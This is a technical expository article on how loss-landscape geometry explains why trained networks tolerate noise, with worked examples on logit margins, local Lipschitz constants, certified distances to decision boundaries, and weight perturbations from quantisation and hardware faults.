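# Loss landscape geometry and robustness to noise: local Lipschitz constants, distance to the decision boundary and basin shape in trained networks

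## Networks, loss and the kinds of noise to be explained

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets the weights so that the function turns inputs, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence, into useful outputs. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong those outputs are on a fixed dataset. The loss landscape is the loss as a function of the weights. Each possible setting of the weights is a location, and the loss there is the height of the ground. Training moves downhill by adjusting the weights to reduce the loss.

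Trained networks often keep working when disturbed. Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, rounded the weights of the language model Qwen3-32B to 4 bits each. Average accuracy on six benchmarks fell by only 0.43 percentage points, although the model had not been trained with rounding. One geometric explanation for this kind of tolerance is that the output changes slowly, the weights lie far from any setting at which a prediction flips, and the loss stays low over a wide region.

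### A three-class example

Suppose a classifier sorts inputs into cats, dogs and horses, and an input is two numbers, $x = (2, 1)$. The classifier has two weights per class. To score a class, it multiplies each input number by the matching weight and adds the results.

| Class | Weights | Logit | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cat | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.844 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.114 |
| horse | (1, −2) | 0 | 0.042 |

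The raw scores are called logits, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_k$ into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum, so $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Here the three exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, so the cat's probability is 0.844.

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, compares these probabilities with the true label. The label puts probability 1 on the correct class and 0 on the rest, so all but one term of the general formula vanish, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class (derivation in Yayla and Kumar, 2026, *MCEL*). The loss is $-\ln 0.844 = 0.170$ if the input is a cat and 2.170 if it is a dog.

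The logit margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class. If the correct class is cat, the margin is $3 - 1 = 2$; if it is dog, the margin is $1 - 3 = -2$, which is negative because the prediction is wrong. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (Evans and Tanner, 2026) uses this definition. Yayla and Kumar instead subtract the runner-up's logit from the predicted class's logit, so their margin is never negative. The two definitions agree whenever the prediction is right.

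The decision boundary is the set of points where the margin is zero. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, describe the boundary between two classes as the set of inputs where their logits are equal. At $x = (2, 0)$ the example's logits are 2, 0 and 2, so cat and horse tie and the point lies on the boundary between them.

Language models are also classifiers, since they choose the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the whole vocabulary, which gives about 128,000 classes for Llama 3. *Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) defines a token's margin as a difference of log-probabilities. This equals the logit margin, because the softmax denominator cancels in the subtraction. When the margin is near zero, a small disturbance may flip the choice.

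### One loss, two sets of variables

The loss on an example depends on both the input and the weights. Changing the input with the weights fixed is a move through input space, while changing the weights with the data fixed is a move through parameter space. The toy classifier has a two-dimensional input space and a six-dimensional parameter space.

The decision boundary exists in both input space and parameter space. Evans and Tanner illustrate this with a small network and a single fixed input. As they change the final-layer weights by increasing amounts, the class regions shift until a boundary runs through the input. At that point, the weights are on the decision boundary in parameter space.

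Three kinds of derivative describe what happens near a point, and each comes in an input version and a weight version:

- The gradient lists the first derivatives of the loss. In the example the input gradient is $(-0.114, -0.126)$, so a small increase in either input number lowers the loss. The weight gradient has six entries.
- The Jacobian is the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs, here the logits. With respect to the input it has three rows and two columns, and for this classifier it is simply the table of weights. With respect to the weights it has three rows and six columns.
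- The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and it describes curvature. It is two by two for the input and six by six for the weights.

Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, put gradient and Hessian together in the standard second-order approximation for a small input change $r$:

$$\ell(x + r) \approx \ell(x) + r^T \nabla_x \ell(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^T \nabla_x^2 \ell(x)\, r$$

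The same formula works for a weight change, but the relative importance of its terms is different. Training pushes the average weight gradient towards zero, so near the trained weights the curvature term accounts for most of the change in loss. Ordinary training does not push the input gradient towards zero. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report that in most networks the smallest label-changing input perturbation points almost exactly along that gradient. They also use "loss landscape" for the loss as a function of the input. In the literature on flat minima, "loss landscape" and "Hessian" without a qualifier refer to the weights.

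### From a margin to a distance

A margin is measured in logits, so it has to be divided by a rate of change before it can be compared with noise in pixels or weights. If the correct class leads by 2 logits, and the lead can shrink by at most 1 logit for each unit of movement, the boundary is at least 2 units away.

For a linear classifier, the division gives the exact distance to the decision boundary. The formula in *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) divides the difference in scores for each rival class by the length of the difference between the two weight vectors, then takes the smallest result. In the example, cat leads dog by 2 and the weight vectors differ by $(1, 0)$, of length 1, so that boundary is 2 units away. Cat leads horse by 3, but those weight vectors differ by $(0, 3)$, of length 3, so that boundary is 1 unit away. The nearest boundary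 is therefore with horse, the class with the lowest score, and the logit margin alone is not enough to identify it.

The ranking changes in parameter space. With the input fixed, any score difference can shrink by at most $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$ per unit of weight change, so the distance is 0.63 to a cat–dog flip and 0.95 to a cat–horse flip.

Doubling all six weights shows why the margin must be divided by its rate of change. The margin doubles to 4 and the loss drops from 0.170 to 0.021, but no boundary in input space moves, because the rate of change also doubles. Although the distance in parameter space doubles, so do the weights, and noise proportional to each weight's size flips exactly as many predictions as before. Yayla and Kumar argue that the margin governs how well a network tolerates bit errors, and their margin-enlarging loss improved accuracy by up to 15% at an error rate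 of 1%. But a larger margin helps only if the rate of change does not grow along with it.

The rate at which a deep network's output changes varies from point to point. The local Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input (or weight) change within a stated neighbourhood. Dividing the output change needed to reach the decision boundary by this constant gives a guaranteed minimum distance to the boundary, provided that distance lies within the neighbourhood. Dividing by the rate at the starting point gives only an estimate.

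### Four kinds of disturbance

A disturbance can affect a network's inputs or its weights, and its direction can be random or chosen to do the most harm. The four combinations need separate treatment because a network can tolerate one and fail completely under another.

Random input noise represents disturbances such as sensor grain and measurement error, and is usually modeled by adding an independent draw from a Gaussian (a bell curve) to every input value. According to Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, most practical networks change the label they assign only when this noise is very large. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, test a fixed network with such noise. They scale the noise to the natural spread of each feature, raise it in small steps, and at each step find the error level that the network stays under with 95%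 probability. They distinguish this test from the older practice of adding noise during training to improve the network.

A worst-case input change, or adversarial perturbation, is found by searching for either the smallest change that alters the label or the most damaging change of a given size. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note that such changes exist for virtually every correctly classified input and can be too small for a person to see. A single input can also have many of them, in different directions. Paiton and colleagues took 100 correctly classified test images, found the nearest boundary point for each, and then repeatedly searched for another at right angles to all the directions already found. For an ordinarily trained network, the changes became noticeable to the eye only beyond the fiftieth direction.

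Random weight noise has several sources, and they differ a good deal in severity:

- Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits by rounding it to a nearby value. *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) reports that 4-bit rounding raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 3.4–4.5% on the small language model nanoGPT and by 10.2–14.6% on Pythia-70M. Rounding is deterministic, so "random" is a loose description. The errors simply have no systematic aim at what would hurt the network.
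- Analog chips carry out the multiplications inside the memory, with imprecise weights. Feng and colleagues model this by multiplying each weight by $1 + \sigma Z$, where $Z$ is a Gaussian draw that stays fixed for the whole run. In partly on-chip measurements at an effective $\sigma$ of 0.15, the accuracy of Llama-3 8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 0.748 to 0.512.
- Memory at low voltage saves energy but flips stored bits. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021), in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, find these errors much more severe than rounding, which makes sense: flipping a leading bit can move a weight across half its range.
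- Processors also fail. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) lists cosmic radiation, manufacturing defects and wear among the causes.

Independent random noise is a poor model for the last of these. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), which simulated faults in a production-class graphics processor, found that the resulting errors were structured and that only a minority were single-bit flips.

A worst-case weight change is the most damaging change of a given size to the weights. Stutz and colleagues searched for harmful bit flips in image classifiers, and up to 320 of them pushed the test error above 90%, the chance level for ten classes. Training with such bit flips reduced the error to 26.22%. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared random and worst-case weight changes of equal length. Benchmark scores stayed nearly constant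 over a range of random changes but collapsed after a very short step in the worst direction.

Wrong training labels are also called noise, but they corrupt the data a network learns from rather than disturbing the trained network. An early experiment in *Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) shows how easily the two can be confused. Its 200 training points had Gaussian noise on the inputs, and each label was wrong with probability 0.05. No method could get below 9.27% errors on the test data. Standard training ended 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points above that floor, and the paper's own method ended at most 0.25 points above it. The result concerns how well training avoids memorising bad examples, and is little evidence of how a trained network copes with a later disturbance.

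### The explanation as three claims

The geometric explanation breaks down into three claims that experiments can check separately.

1. The output changes slowly. Near typical inputs, or near the trained weights, the local Lipschitz constant is small relative to the margin.
2. The boundary is far. The smallest weight change that flips a prediction is large compared with the noise that rounding or hardware adds.
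3. The basin is wide. The basin is the region around the trained weights in which the loss, or a benchmark score, stays within a stated threshold, and the noise does not carry the weights out of it.

A large margin and a small local Lipschitz constant together imply a distant decision boundary, because the margin divided by the constant gives a lower bound on the distance. Basin shape is less closely tied to these two because the loss is averaged over a dataset, so a basin can be wide even when many individual predictions are close to a boundary. When Chen, Beyer and colleagues rounded Qwen3-32B to lower precision, the model's top-ranked next token changed at roughly 8 to 13% of positions, depending on the text, while the benchmark average barely changed.

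In the same experiment, Chen, Beyer and colleagues also rounded the weights of a randomly initialised copy of the model. The relative error in the weights was nearly the same as in the trained model, but the error in the network's final internal state was 5.5 times as large. The closeness of the rounded weights to the originals therefore doesn't explain why rounding is harmless in the trained model. Some property acquired in training must account for the difference, though it need not be one of the three above.

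### Where the idea of flatness came from

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1994), in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, proposed searching for large connected regions of parameter space in which the error stays roughly constant. They argued that weights in such a flat region need little precision, so they can be described in fewer bits, and that a network with a short description should overfit less. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, brought the idea into deep learning. They compared training that estimates each step from 256 examples with training that uses a tenth of the dataset at a time. On one small image classifier, both methods fitted the training data almost perfectly, but test accuracy was 80.04% for the small batches and 77.26% for the large ones. Within a tiny box around the trained weights, the loss could rise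 about 25 times as far for the large-batch solution. Keskar and colleagues concluded that large batches lead to sharp minima and that sharp minima generalise poorly. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) studied the same accuracy gap, and the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes later work that traced it to too few weight updates and closed it by allowing more. The link between flatness and generalisation is still disputed. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that standard regularisation methods often lead to both sharper minima and better test accuracy.

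This work was concerned first with generalisation, meaning accuracy on new but undisturbed data, and mentioned robustness only in passing. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber remarked that one of their two flatness conditions amounts to a "fault tolerance condition". Keskar and colleagues separated robustness "to the data" from robustness "to the solution", roughly the distinction between input space and parameter space. They also tried training on adversarial inputs to fix the large-batch problem, but it did not improve generalisation.

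## Local Lipschitz constants: how fast the output can change

Dividing a margin by a local Lipschitz constant gives a guaranteed minimum distance to the decision boundary. How useful this guarantee is depends on the neighbourhood chosen and on how closely one can measure the constant.

### Global and local constants

The global Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ is the smallest number $L$ for which

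$$\|f(u) - f(v)\| \le L\,\|u - v\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs $u$ and $v$. The double bars stand for ordinary Euclidean length. The local constant satisfies the same inequality, but $u$ and $v$ range only over a stated neighbourhood. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, take the neighbourhood to be a ball of a given radius around one input. Shrinking the ball can lower the local constant but never raise it, so a local constant means little unless its radius comes with it.

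For a differentiable function, the local constant equals the largest Jacobian norm in the ball. The norm of a matrix here is its spectral norm, the greatest factor by which it stretches any vector. The proof has two halves. Move in a straight line from $u$ to $v$, which stays inside the ball, and add up the small output changes on the way:

$$f(v) - f(u) = \int_0^1 J(u + t(v-u))\,(v-u)\,dt$$

The network stretches each step on this path by at most the largest Jacobian norm, so the same limit holds for the whole path, and the local Lipschitz constant can't exceed that norm. The constant can't be smaller either, because at the point where the Jacobian norm is largest, a small enough step in the direction the Jacobian stretches most gives a ratio of output change to input change as close to the norm as one likes.

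The common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has no derivative at zero. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) handles such kinks by using the limits of the Jacobians at smooth points approaching the kink.

The Lipschitz constant for the weights is defined the same way, except that the input is fixed and the weights change. For the cat–dog–horse classifier at $(2, 1)$, a unit of weight change moves the logits by at most the length of the input, $\sqrt{5}$. A network with two or more layers has no global constant for the weights, only local ones. In the smallest case, $f = w_2 w_1 x$, the derivative with respect to $w_1$ is $w_2 x$, which grows without limit as $w_2$ grows. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with built-in Lipschitz bounds, mention a use for such constants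 in differential privacy, where a bound on the weight gradient determines how much noise is needed to hide any single training example.

### A guaranteed distance

Let $m(x)$ be the logit margin at a correctly classified input, and let $L_m$ be the local constant of the margin function within radius $r$. Moving a distance $d$ inside the ball lowers the margin by at most $L_m d$, so the margin stays positive as long as $d$ is less than $m(x)/L_m$. Hence

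$$\text{distance to the decision boundary} \;\ge\; \min\!\left(r,\ \frac{m(x)}{L_m}\right)$$

The $r$ in this formula is necessary because the network's output may change faster than $L_m$ outside the ball, where the quotient guarantees nothing. The same argument works in parameter space, using a Lipschitz constant with respect to the weights.

Software usually computes the constant $L$ of the whole logit vector rather than the constant $L_m$ of the margin. The difference between two logits changes by at most $\sqrt{2}$ times as much as the vector does, so $L_m \le \sqrt{2}L$. The maximum occurs when one logit rises, the other falls by the same amount and the rest stay fixed. Brau and colleagues use the resulting guarantee, $m/(\sqrt{2}L)$, which takes a single forward pass to compute once $L$ is known.

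This convenience weakens the guarantee, as the cat–dog–horse classifier shows. Its logit vector has a Lipschitz constant of 2.50, so the margin of 2 guarantees a distance of only 0.57. The margin function has a constant of 3, which guarantees 0.67. Dividing the lead over each rival by that lead's own rate of change, as before, gives the true distance of 1.

This kind of guarantee covers only the stability of a prediction. If a network misclassifies an input, the same formula, with the predicted class in place of the correct one, guarantees that nearby inputs get the same wrong class.

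### A worked example

Let the margin of a two-class classifier be

$$f(x) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$$

and let the input be $(1, -1)$, where the margin is 3. As a two-layer network, the first layer multiplies $x_1$ by 3 and $x_2$ by 4, the ReLUs follow, and the second layer subtracts. The first weight matrix has norm 4 and the second, $(1, -1)$, has norm $\sqrt{2}$. The product of the layer norms is 5.66.

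The true constants come from the gradient, which takes only four values:

| Region | Gradient | Norm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $x_1 > 0$, $x_2 > 0$ | (3, −4) | 5 |
| $x_1 > 0$, $x_2 < 0$ | (3, 0) | 3 |
| $x_1 < 0$, $x_2 > 0$ | (0, −4) | 4 |
| $x_1 < 0$, $x_2 < 0$ | (0, 0) | 0 |

The global constant is 5. A ball of radius 1 around the input just fits inside the second region, so the local constant for that radius is 3. Dividing the margin of 3 by each constant gives a guaranteed distance of 0.53 using the product, 0.6 using the global constant and 1 using the local constant. The true distance is also 1, because moving $x_1$ from 1 to 0 brings the margin to zero.

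A radius that is too small or too large weakens the guarantee. With radius 0.5, the local constant is still 3, but the guarantee extends only to 0.5. With radius 2, the ball reaches into the first region, so the constant rises to 5 and the guarantee falls back to 0.6.

The product of the layer norms depends on how the weights are split between the layers. Moving the factors 3 and 4 into the second layer leaves $f$ unchanged, but the layer norms become 1 and 5, so the product falls from 5.66 to 5. The original product is too large because the first layer stretches the $x_2$ axis most, while the second responds most strongly along the diagonal.

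### How to measure the constant, and which way each method errs

Computing the exact constant of a network is NP-hard, so no known method does it in reasonable time for large networks. Practical methods return estimates that are either too low or too high. A low estimate overstates the distance to the decision boundary, which makes a guarantee based on it false. With a high estimate the guarantee still holds, but the guaranteed distance may be too small to be useful.

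| Method | Error | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jacobian norms at sampled points | too low | one Jacobian norm per point |
| Power iteration on one Jacobian | too low | one forward and one backward product per step |
| Product of layer norms | too high | one spectral norm per layer |
| Semidefinite programming | too high | under a second to hours, on small networks |

**Sampled gradients.** The simplest method computes the Jacobian norm at many points and keeps the largest. This estimate can be too low, because a steeper point may lie between the samples, but it can't be too high. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, applied the method to image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs. Each Jacobian has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns, and they estimate that covering the full training set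 at a single checkpoint would take almost as much computation as training the network. They used 200,000 images for one network and 50,000 for another. They also tried comparing outputs at pairs of points, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the sample size, and the estimates were worse. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, also lists extreme value theory as an estimation method. It fits a distribution to sampled maxima and extrapolates beyond them, so its estimates can be too high or too low.

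**Power iteration.** Finding the norm of a large Jacobian directly takes a lot of computation, but power iteration can estimate it. The method starts from an arbitrary direction, multiplies it by the Jacobian and then by the Jacobian's transpose, rescales, and repeats. The direction gradually turns towards the one the Jacobian stretches most. Automatic differentiation computes both products without storing the matrix. For the cat–dog–horse classifier, starting from the direction $(1, 0)$, the estimates are 1.41, 1.90, 2.40 and 2.49, and the true norm is 2.50.

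The estimates approach the norm from below, so stopping early gives a constant that is too small. Brau and colleagues warn that this inflates certificates, and they recommend Gram iteration, which works on the matrix instead of a vector and approaches the norm from above. Even a fully converged norm describes only one point, so it is still a lower estimate of the constant for any ball around that point. Programming errors can also make a certificate false. Brau and colleagues cite a formal check that found exploitable flaws in one published certifier. In one demonstration, the certifier certified 98.42% of a test set as robust at a radius within which attacks succeeded on a large share of the images.

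**Products of layer norms.** If one function has Lipschitz constant $L_1$ and the next has $L_2$, their composition has a constant of at most $L_1 L_2$. A linear layer's constant is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, and a ReLU's is 1. Multiplying the constants of all the layers takes little computation and gives an upper bound that holds for every input.

The excess compounds with depth. A residual block, which adds a layer's output to its own input, has a bound of 1 plus the constant of the inner layer. Sixteen such blocks whose inner layers each have constant 1 give a bound of $2^{16} = 65{,}536$. Overestimated constants for activation functions compound in the same way. Luo and colleagues found that earlier papers had used 1 for both sigmoid and softmax, but the correct values are 1/4 and 1/2. With ten sigmoid layers, that error would inflate the bound by a factor of more than a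 million.

**Semidefinite programming.** This is a type of optimisation in which the unknowns must keep a certain matrix free of negative eigenvalues. LipSDP, the best-known method of this type, starts from the fact that the slope of a ReLU lies between 0 and 1. For any two inputs, let $\Delta v$ be the difference between the numbers entering a neuron and $\Delta z$ the difference between the numbers leaving it. The limits on the slope force

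$$\Delta z\,(\Delta z - \Delta v) \le 0$$

LipSDP multiplies each neuron's inequality by a non-negative weight and adds the results. It then searches for the weights that give the smallest provable constant for the network. Because the calculation treats all layers together, a direction that one layer stretches and the next suppresses no longer contributes its full stretch to the constant. For the worked example, the method gives 5, the exact global constant.

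ECLipsE-Gen-Local makes two changes to this scheme. It narrows the slope limits to those that can occur within the chosen ball, and it replaces the single large program by a sequence of small ones. At each layer the algorithm

1. bounds how far each neuron's incoming number can move while the input stays in the ball,
2. narrows the slope limits to that range,
3. solves a small program for the layer and passes a summary matrix on to the next.

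Within a ball of radius 0.9 in the worked example, the first neuron's input of 3 can change by at most 2.7, so it stays positive and the neuron's slope is exactly 1. The second neuron's input of −4 can change by at most 3.6, so it stays negative and the slope is exactly 0. The network is therefore linear throughout the ball, and the bound equals the true local constant, 3.

Xu and Sivaranjani compared the methods on networks with random weights. These are the results for one with 25 layers of 60 neurons, where the local method used a ball of radius 1:

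| Method | Upper bound | Seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product of layer norms | 106,596 | – |
| LipSDP, one multiplier per neuron | 7.95 | 417 |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local, most accurate variant | 0.002 | 36 |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local, closed-form variant | 206 | 0.3 |

The comparison somewhat favors the local method, because LipSDP's bound has to hold over the entire input space. Even so, the local bound isn't always tighter. For the network with 20 layers of the same width, the most accurate local variant gave 3.83 and LipSDP gave 1.62. Solving layer by layer evidently makes the bound somewhat looser. The largest networks tested had 70 layers of 120 neurons, all fully connected, and Xu and Sivaranjani leave convolutional and residual networks to future work.

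They also bounded the local Lipschitz constant of a 30-layer network on shrinking balls around a fixed input. The product of layer norms was $3.07 \times 10^{10}$, and the Jacobian norm at the centre, which is a lower bound, was 0.0015. The most accurate variant gave an upper bound of 84,710 at radius 1/5 and 0.0090 at radius 1/25. At radius 1/3125 the upper bound matched the lower bound, so the true constant is known there. At the larger radii the true constant could lie anywhere between the two bounds, and the drop in the upper bound may come from the method as much as from the network.

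### Why attention has no useful global constant

The methods that bound the constant from above assume that each layer has a Lipschitz constant, but the attention layers of language models don't have one. An attention layer replaces each token's vector with a weighted average over all tokens, and the weights depend on products between tokens. The input therefore affects both the values being averaged and their weights.

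Two tokens with one number each, $a$ and $b$, are enough to show the problem. With all learned weights set to 1, the first token's output is

$$b + p\,(a - b), \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(a-b)}}$$

At $a = 0$ the derivative of this output with respect to $a$ is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{b^2}{4}$. This equals 25.5 for $b = 10$ and 2,500.5 for $b = 100$, and it grows without bound, so no finite Lipschitz constant holds for all $b$. At $a = 10$ and $b = 0$, the first token's attention weight on itself is nearly 1, and the derivative is also close to 1. The local Lipschitz constant of a single layer can therefore vary greatly between inputs.

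Restricting the inputs to a ball gives a finite bound. Luo and colleagues collect several such bounds from the literature, and these bounds grow with the size of the input and the length of the sequence. One contains the factor $n(n+1)$ for $n$ tokens, which is about a million for 1,000 tokens. A more recent bound includes the Jacobian of the softmax, which shrinks to zero as attention concentrates on one token, so it reflects both the calm and steep cases in the example.

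Transformers, the networks built from attention layers, normalise each token's vector, which limits its size. But according to Brau and colleagues, normalisation has no finite Lipschitz constant either, because its amplification grows without limit as the numbers within a token's vector approach one another. They know of no transformer with certified distances comparable to those of convolutional networks. Text poses a further difficulty because it is discrete, so one line of work they describe certifies robustness to a number of edits instead of a Euclidean distance.

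For large language models, then, the practical evidence on input sensitivity consists of sampled Jacobians, which err on the low side.

### A standard and a regularised network compared

Xu and Sivaranjani tested whether their bounds track actual robustness on MNIST, a dataset of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. They trained two networks, each with three hidden layers of 128 neurons. They trained one with ordinary cross-entropy loss and added a penalty on the size of the input Jacobian for the other. Both reached at least 98% test accuracy.

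For each radius, they computed certified local constants at 20 random points with the intermediate variant of their method. They also searched for adversarial perturbations of that size on the test set. The constants below are averages over the 20 points, and the failure rates are the shares of test images on which the network failed under attack.

| Radius | Constant, standard | Constant, regularised | Failures, standard | Failures, regularised |
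| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 78.7 | 60.0 | 9.65% | 4.25% |
| 1/8 | 78.6 | 58.3 | 2.94% | 2.26% |
| 1/16 | 71.7 | 55.5 | 2.48% | 1.97% |
| 1/64 | 41.3 | 35.9 | 2.04% | 1.90% |
| 1/256 | 17.5 | 7.4 | 1.95% | 1.87% |

At every radius the regularised network has both the smaller constant and the lower failure rate. Xu and Sivaranjani take this as evidence that the bounds reflect robustness. The ordering supports them, but the gaps between the constants don't match the gaps between the failure rates. At radius 1/256 the constants differ by a factor of 2.4, while the failure rates almost coincide. The remaining failures there are probably images that the networks misclassify even without an attack. At radius 1/2 the standard network fails more than twice as often, but its constant is only 1.3 times as large. The bound at that radius is also the same for all 20 points to within 0.00001,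 so it no longer distinguishes between images. The comparison covers only one pair of networks, so it can't establish how well the constant predicts robustness in general.

The same experiment shows how far a valid guarantee can fall below the true distance. For the regularised network, the product of layer norms is 236, which gives an average guaranteed distance of 0.0020 over the 20 points. The local constants give 0.0122, about six times as much. Xu and Sivaranjani obtained this figure by computing the guarantee at each of eight radii and keeping the largest. For the first point, the guarantee was 0.0115 at radius 1/2 and 0.0145 at radius 1/32. It reached its maximum of 0.0156, equal to the radius itself, at radius 1/64, and smaller radii gave lower values.

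Yet attacks of size 1/2 succeeded on only about 4% of the test images. For most images, the attacks found no boundary within about forty times the average guaranteed distance. Attacks can miss a boundary, so this doesn't prove that the boundaries are that far away, but it suggests that most of the gap comes from loose bounds rather than nearby boundaries.

### What happens during training and with greater width

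In earlier work, Khromov and Singh tracked both a lower and an upper estimate of the Lipschitz constant. The lower estimate is the largest Jacobian norm over the training examples, and the upper estimate is the product of layer norms. They aimed to estimate the constant over the whole region where data occur, which is broader than a ball around one input.

For ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, trained on ImageNet, the two estimates lay about 40 orders of magnitude apart. The upper one was already around $10^{27}$ before training began. Khromov and Singh argue that the true value for realistic inputs lies near the lower estimate, and they ran several checks:

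- On a two-dimensional toy problem they could sample the whole input region densely. The lower estimate was 135.8, the upper one 389.1, and the maximum over a million points 144.2.
- On ResNet-18, a smaller relative, they took the 1,000 images with the largest Jacobian norms and blended them into a million new inputs. The norms rose by less than a factor of two.
- Adding adversarially perturbed images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, raised the lower estimate only marginally.

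In the toy problem, the output changed fastest near the decision boundary. Khromov and Singh suggest that the lower estimate works well because training examples usually have a boundary nearby. Their checks can't rule out a steep spot that none of the samples hit, especially in an input space with 150,528 dimensions. But the upper estimate is so far off that we can learn almost nothing from it about a network of this size.

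Both estimates rise during training. In a fully connected network with 256 neurons per hidden layer, the lower estimate grew 63-fold and the upper one 66-fold. With 65,536 neurons, the lower estimate grew 40-fold and the upper one 10-fold. Cross-entropy can keep falling as the logits grow, which could account for this, but Khromov and Singh saw similar growth with a squared-error loss, whose targets are fixed numbers. Training therefore makes the output more sensitive to the input than it was before training, and the distance to the boundary grows only if the margin grows faster than this sensitivity. According to Luo and colleagues, how the constant evolves during training remains an open problem.

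Width has a different effect. Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The constants rose until the networks were just large enough to fit all the training examples, then fell as width increased further. Test loss followed the same double descent curve. Replacing CIFAR-10 labels with random ones raised the constant as long as a network could still memorise them. When there were too many random labels to memorise, the constant fell, because a network that can't fit the labels does best with a nearly flat output. Very wide networks fitted even random labels with a smaller constant than narrower ones. Extra parameters therefore seem to make the fitted function smoother without any explicit penalty. Training can also lower the constant directly.

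Brau and colleagues compared two networks on a single CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07 in the steepest direction, an average of nearly 150 logits per unit of distance. A network built to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 had a margin of only 0.34, 30 times smaller, but its boundary was guaranteed to be at least 0.24 away, more than three times as far. Random noise rarely points in the steepest direction, so the ordinary network may still tolerate far more of it than 0.07 suggests.

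## Distance to the decision boundary in parameter space

One claim of the geometric explanation is that the smallest weight change that flips a prediction is large compared with the noise from rounding or hardware. Testing this requires defining and computing that distance and expressing it on a scale that allows comparison with the noise.

### One input and a whole dataset

Take an input $x$ that the network classifies correctly, and let $\gamma(x;\theta)$ be its logit margin when the weights are $\theta$. The parameter-space distance is the length of the shortest weight change that brings the margin to zero:

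$$d(x) = \min\{\|\Delta\theta\| : \gamma(x;\theta+\Delta\theta) \le 0\}$$

The length here is the square root of the sum of squared changes over all weights. Letting only one layer change gives a distance for that layer.

Each input in a dataset has its own distance to the decision boundary in parameter space. No weight change smaller than the smallest of these distances flips a correct prediction. A change of size $r$ can lower accuracy by at most the share of inputs whose distance is at most $r$. The actual drop in accuracy is usually smaller, because the most harmful direction differs between inputs. If two inputs need opposite changes to the same weights, one change can't flip both predictions.

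### The last layer

The last layer multiplies a feature vector $z$, the output of the layer before it, by a matrix with one row of weights per class. The lead of the correct class $t$ over a rival $j$ is $(w_t - w_j)\cdot z$. Changing the matrix changes this lead by $(\Delta w_t - \Delta w_j)\cdot z$, so only the changes to these two rows along $z$ affect it.

The shortest change that closes the lead moves the correct class's row against $z$ and the rival's row along $z$ by the same amount, so $\Delta w_t = -az$ and $\Delta w_j = az$. The lead falls by $2a\|z\|^2$ and reaches zero when $a = \gamma/(2\|z\|^2)$. Each row has then moved by $a\|z\|$, and the two together by $\sqrt{2}\,a\|z\|$, which gives

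$$d_{\text{last}} = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{2}\,\|z\|}$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that no other change of this length lowers the margin more. For a margin of 4 and a feature vector of length 10, the distance is $4/14.14 = 0.283$. Changing only the correct class's row would require a change of length 0.4.

The factor $\sqrt{2}\,\|z\|$ is the same for every rival, so the runner-up is always the nearest class in the last layer. Yayla and Kumar train for a wide lead over every other class, because classes besides the runner-up may also have close scores. Only the smallest lead matters against a worst-case change to the last layer, but the other leads can matter for random bit errors, which may occur in any row.

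Lengthening the feature vector $z$ increases the margin but does not move this layer's weights farther from the decision boundary. If $\varphi$ is the angle between $z$ and $w_t - w_j$, the margin equals $\|w_t - w_j\|\,\|z\|\cos\varphi$, and the distance is $\|w_t - w_j\|\cos\varphi/\sqrt{2}$, which does not depend on $\|z\|$.

### An exact minimum for any single layer

Evans and Tanner extend this calculation to layers in the middle of a network. They split the network at layer $N$. The earlier layers turn the input into a vector $z$, the matrix $W_N$ multiplies it, and the later layers turn $W_N z$ into logits. Their theorem gives the smallest change to $W_N$ that produces a prescribed set of new logits:

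1. Choose the target logits. In their experiment, the target lowers the correct class by slightly more than half the margin and raises the runner-up by the same amount.
2. Run the later layers backwards from the target to find the value that $W_N z$ would need to have. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between this value and the present one.
3. Find the smallest matrix $\Delta W$ for which $\Delta W z = \Delta$. The answer is $\Delta W^* = \Delta z^T/\|z\|^2$, and its size is $\|\Delta\|/\|z\|$.

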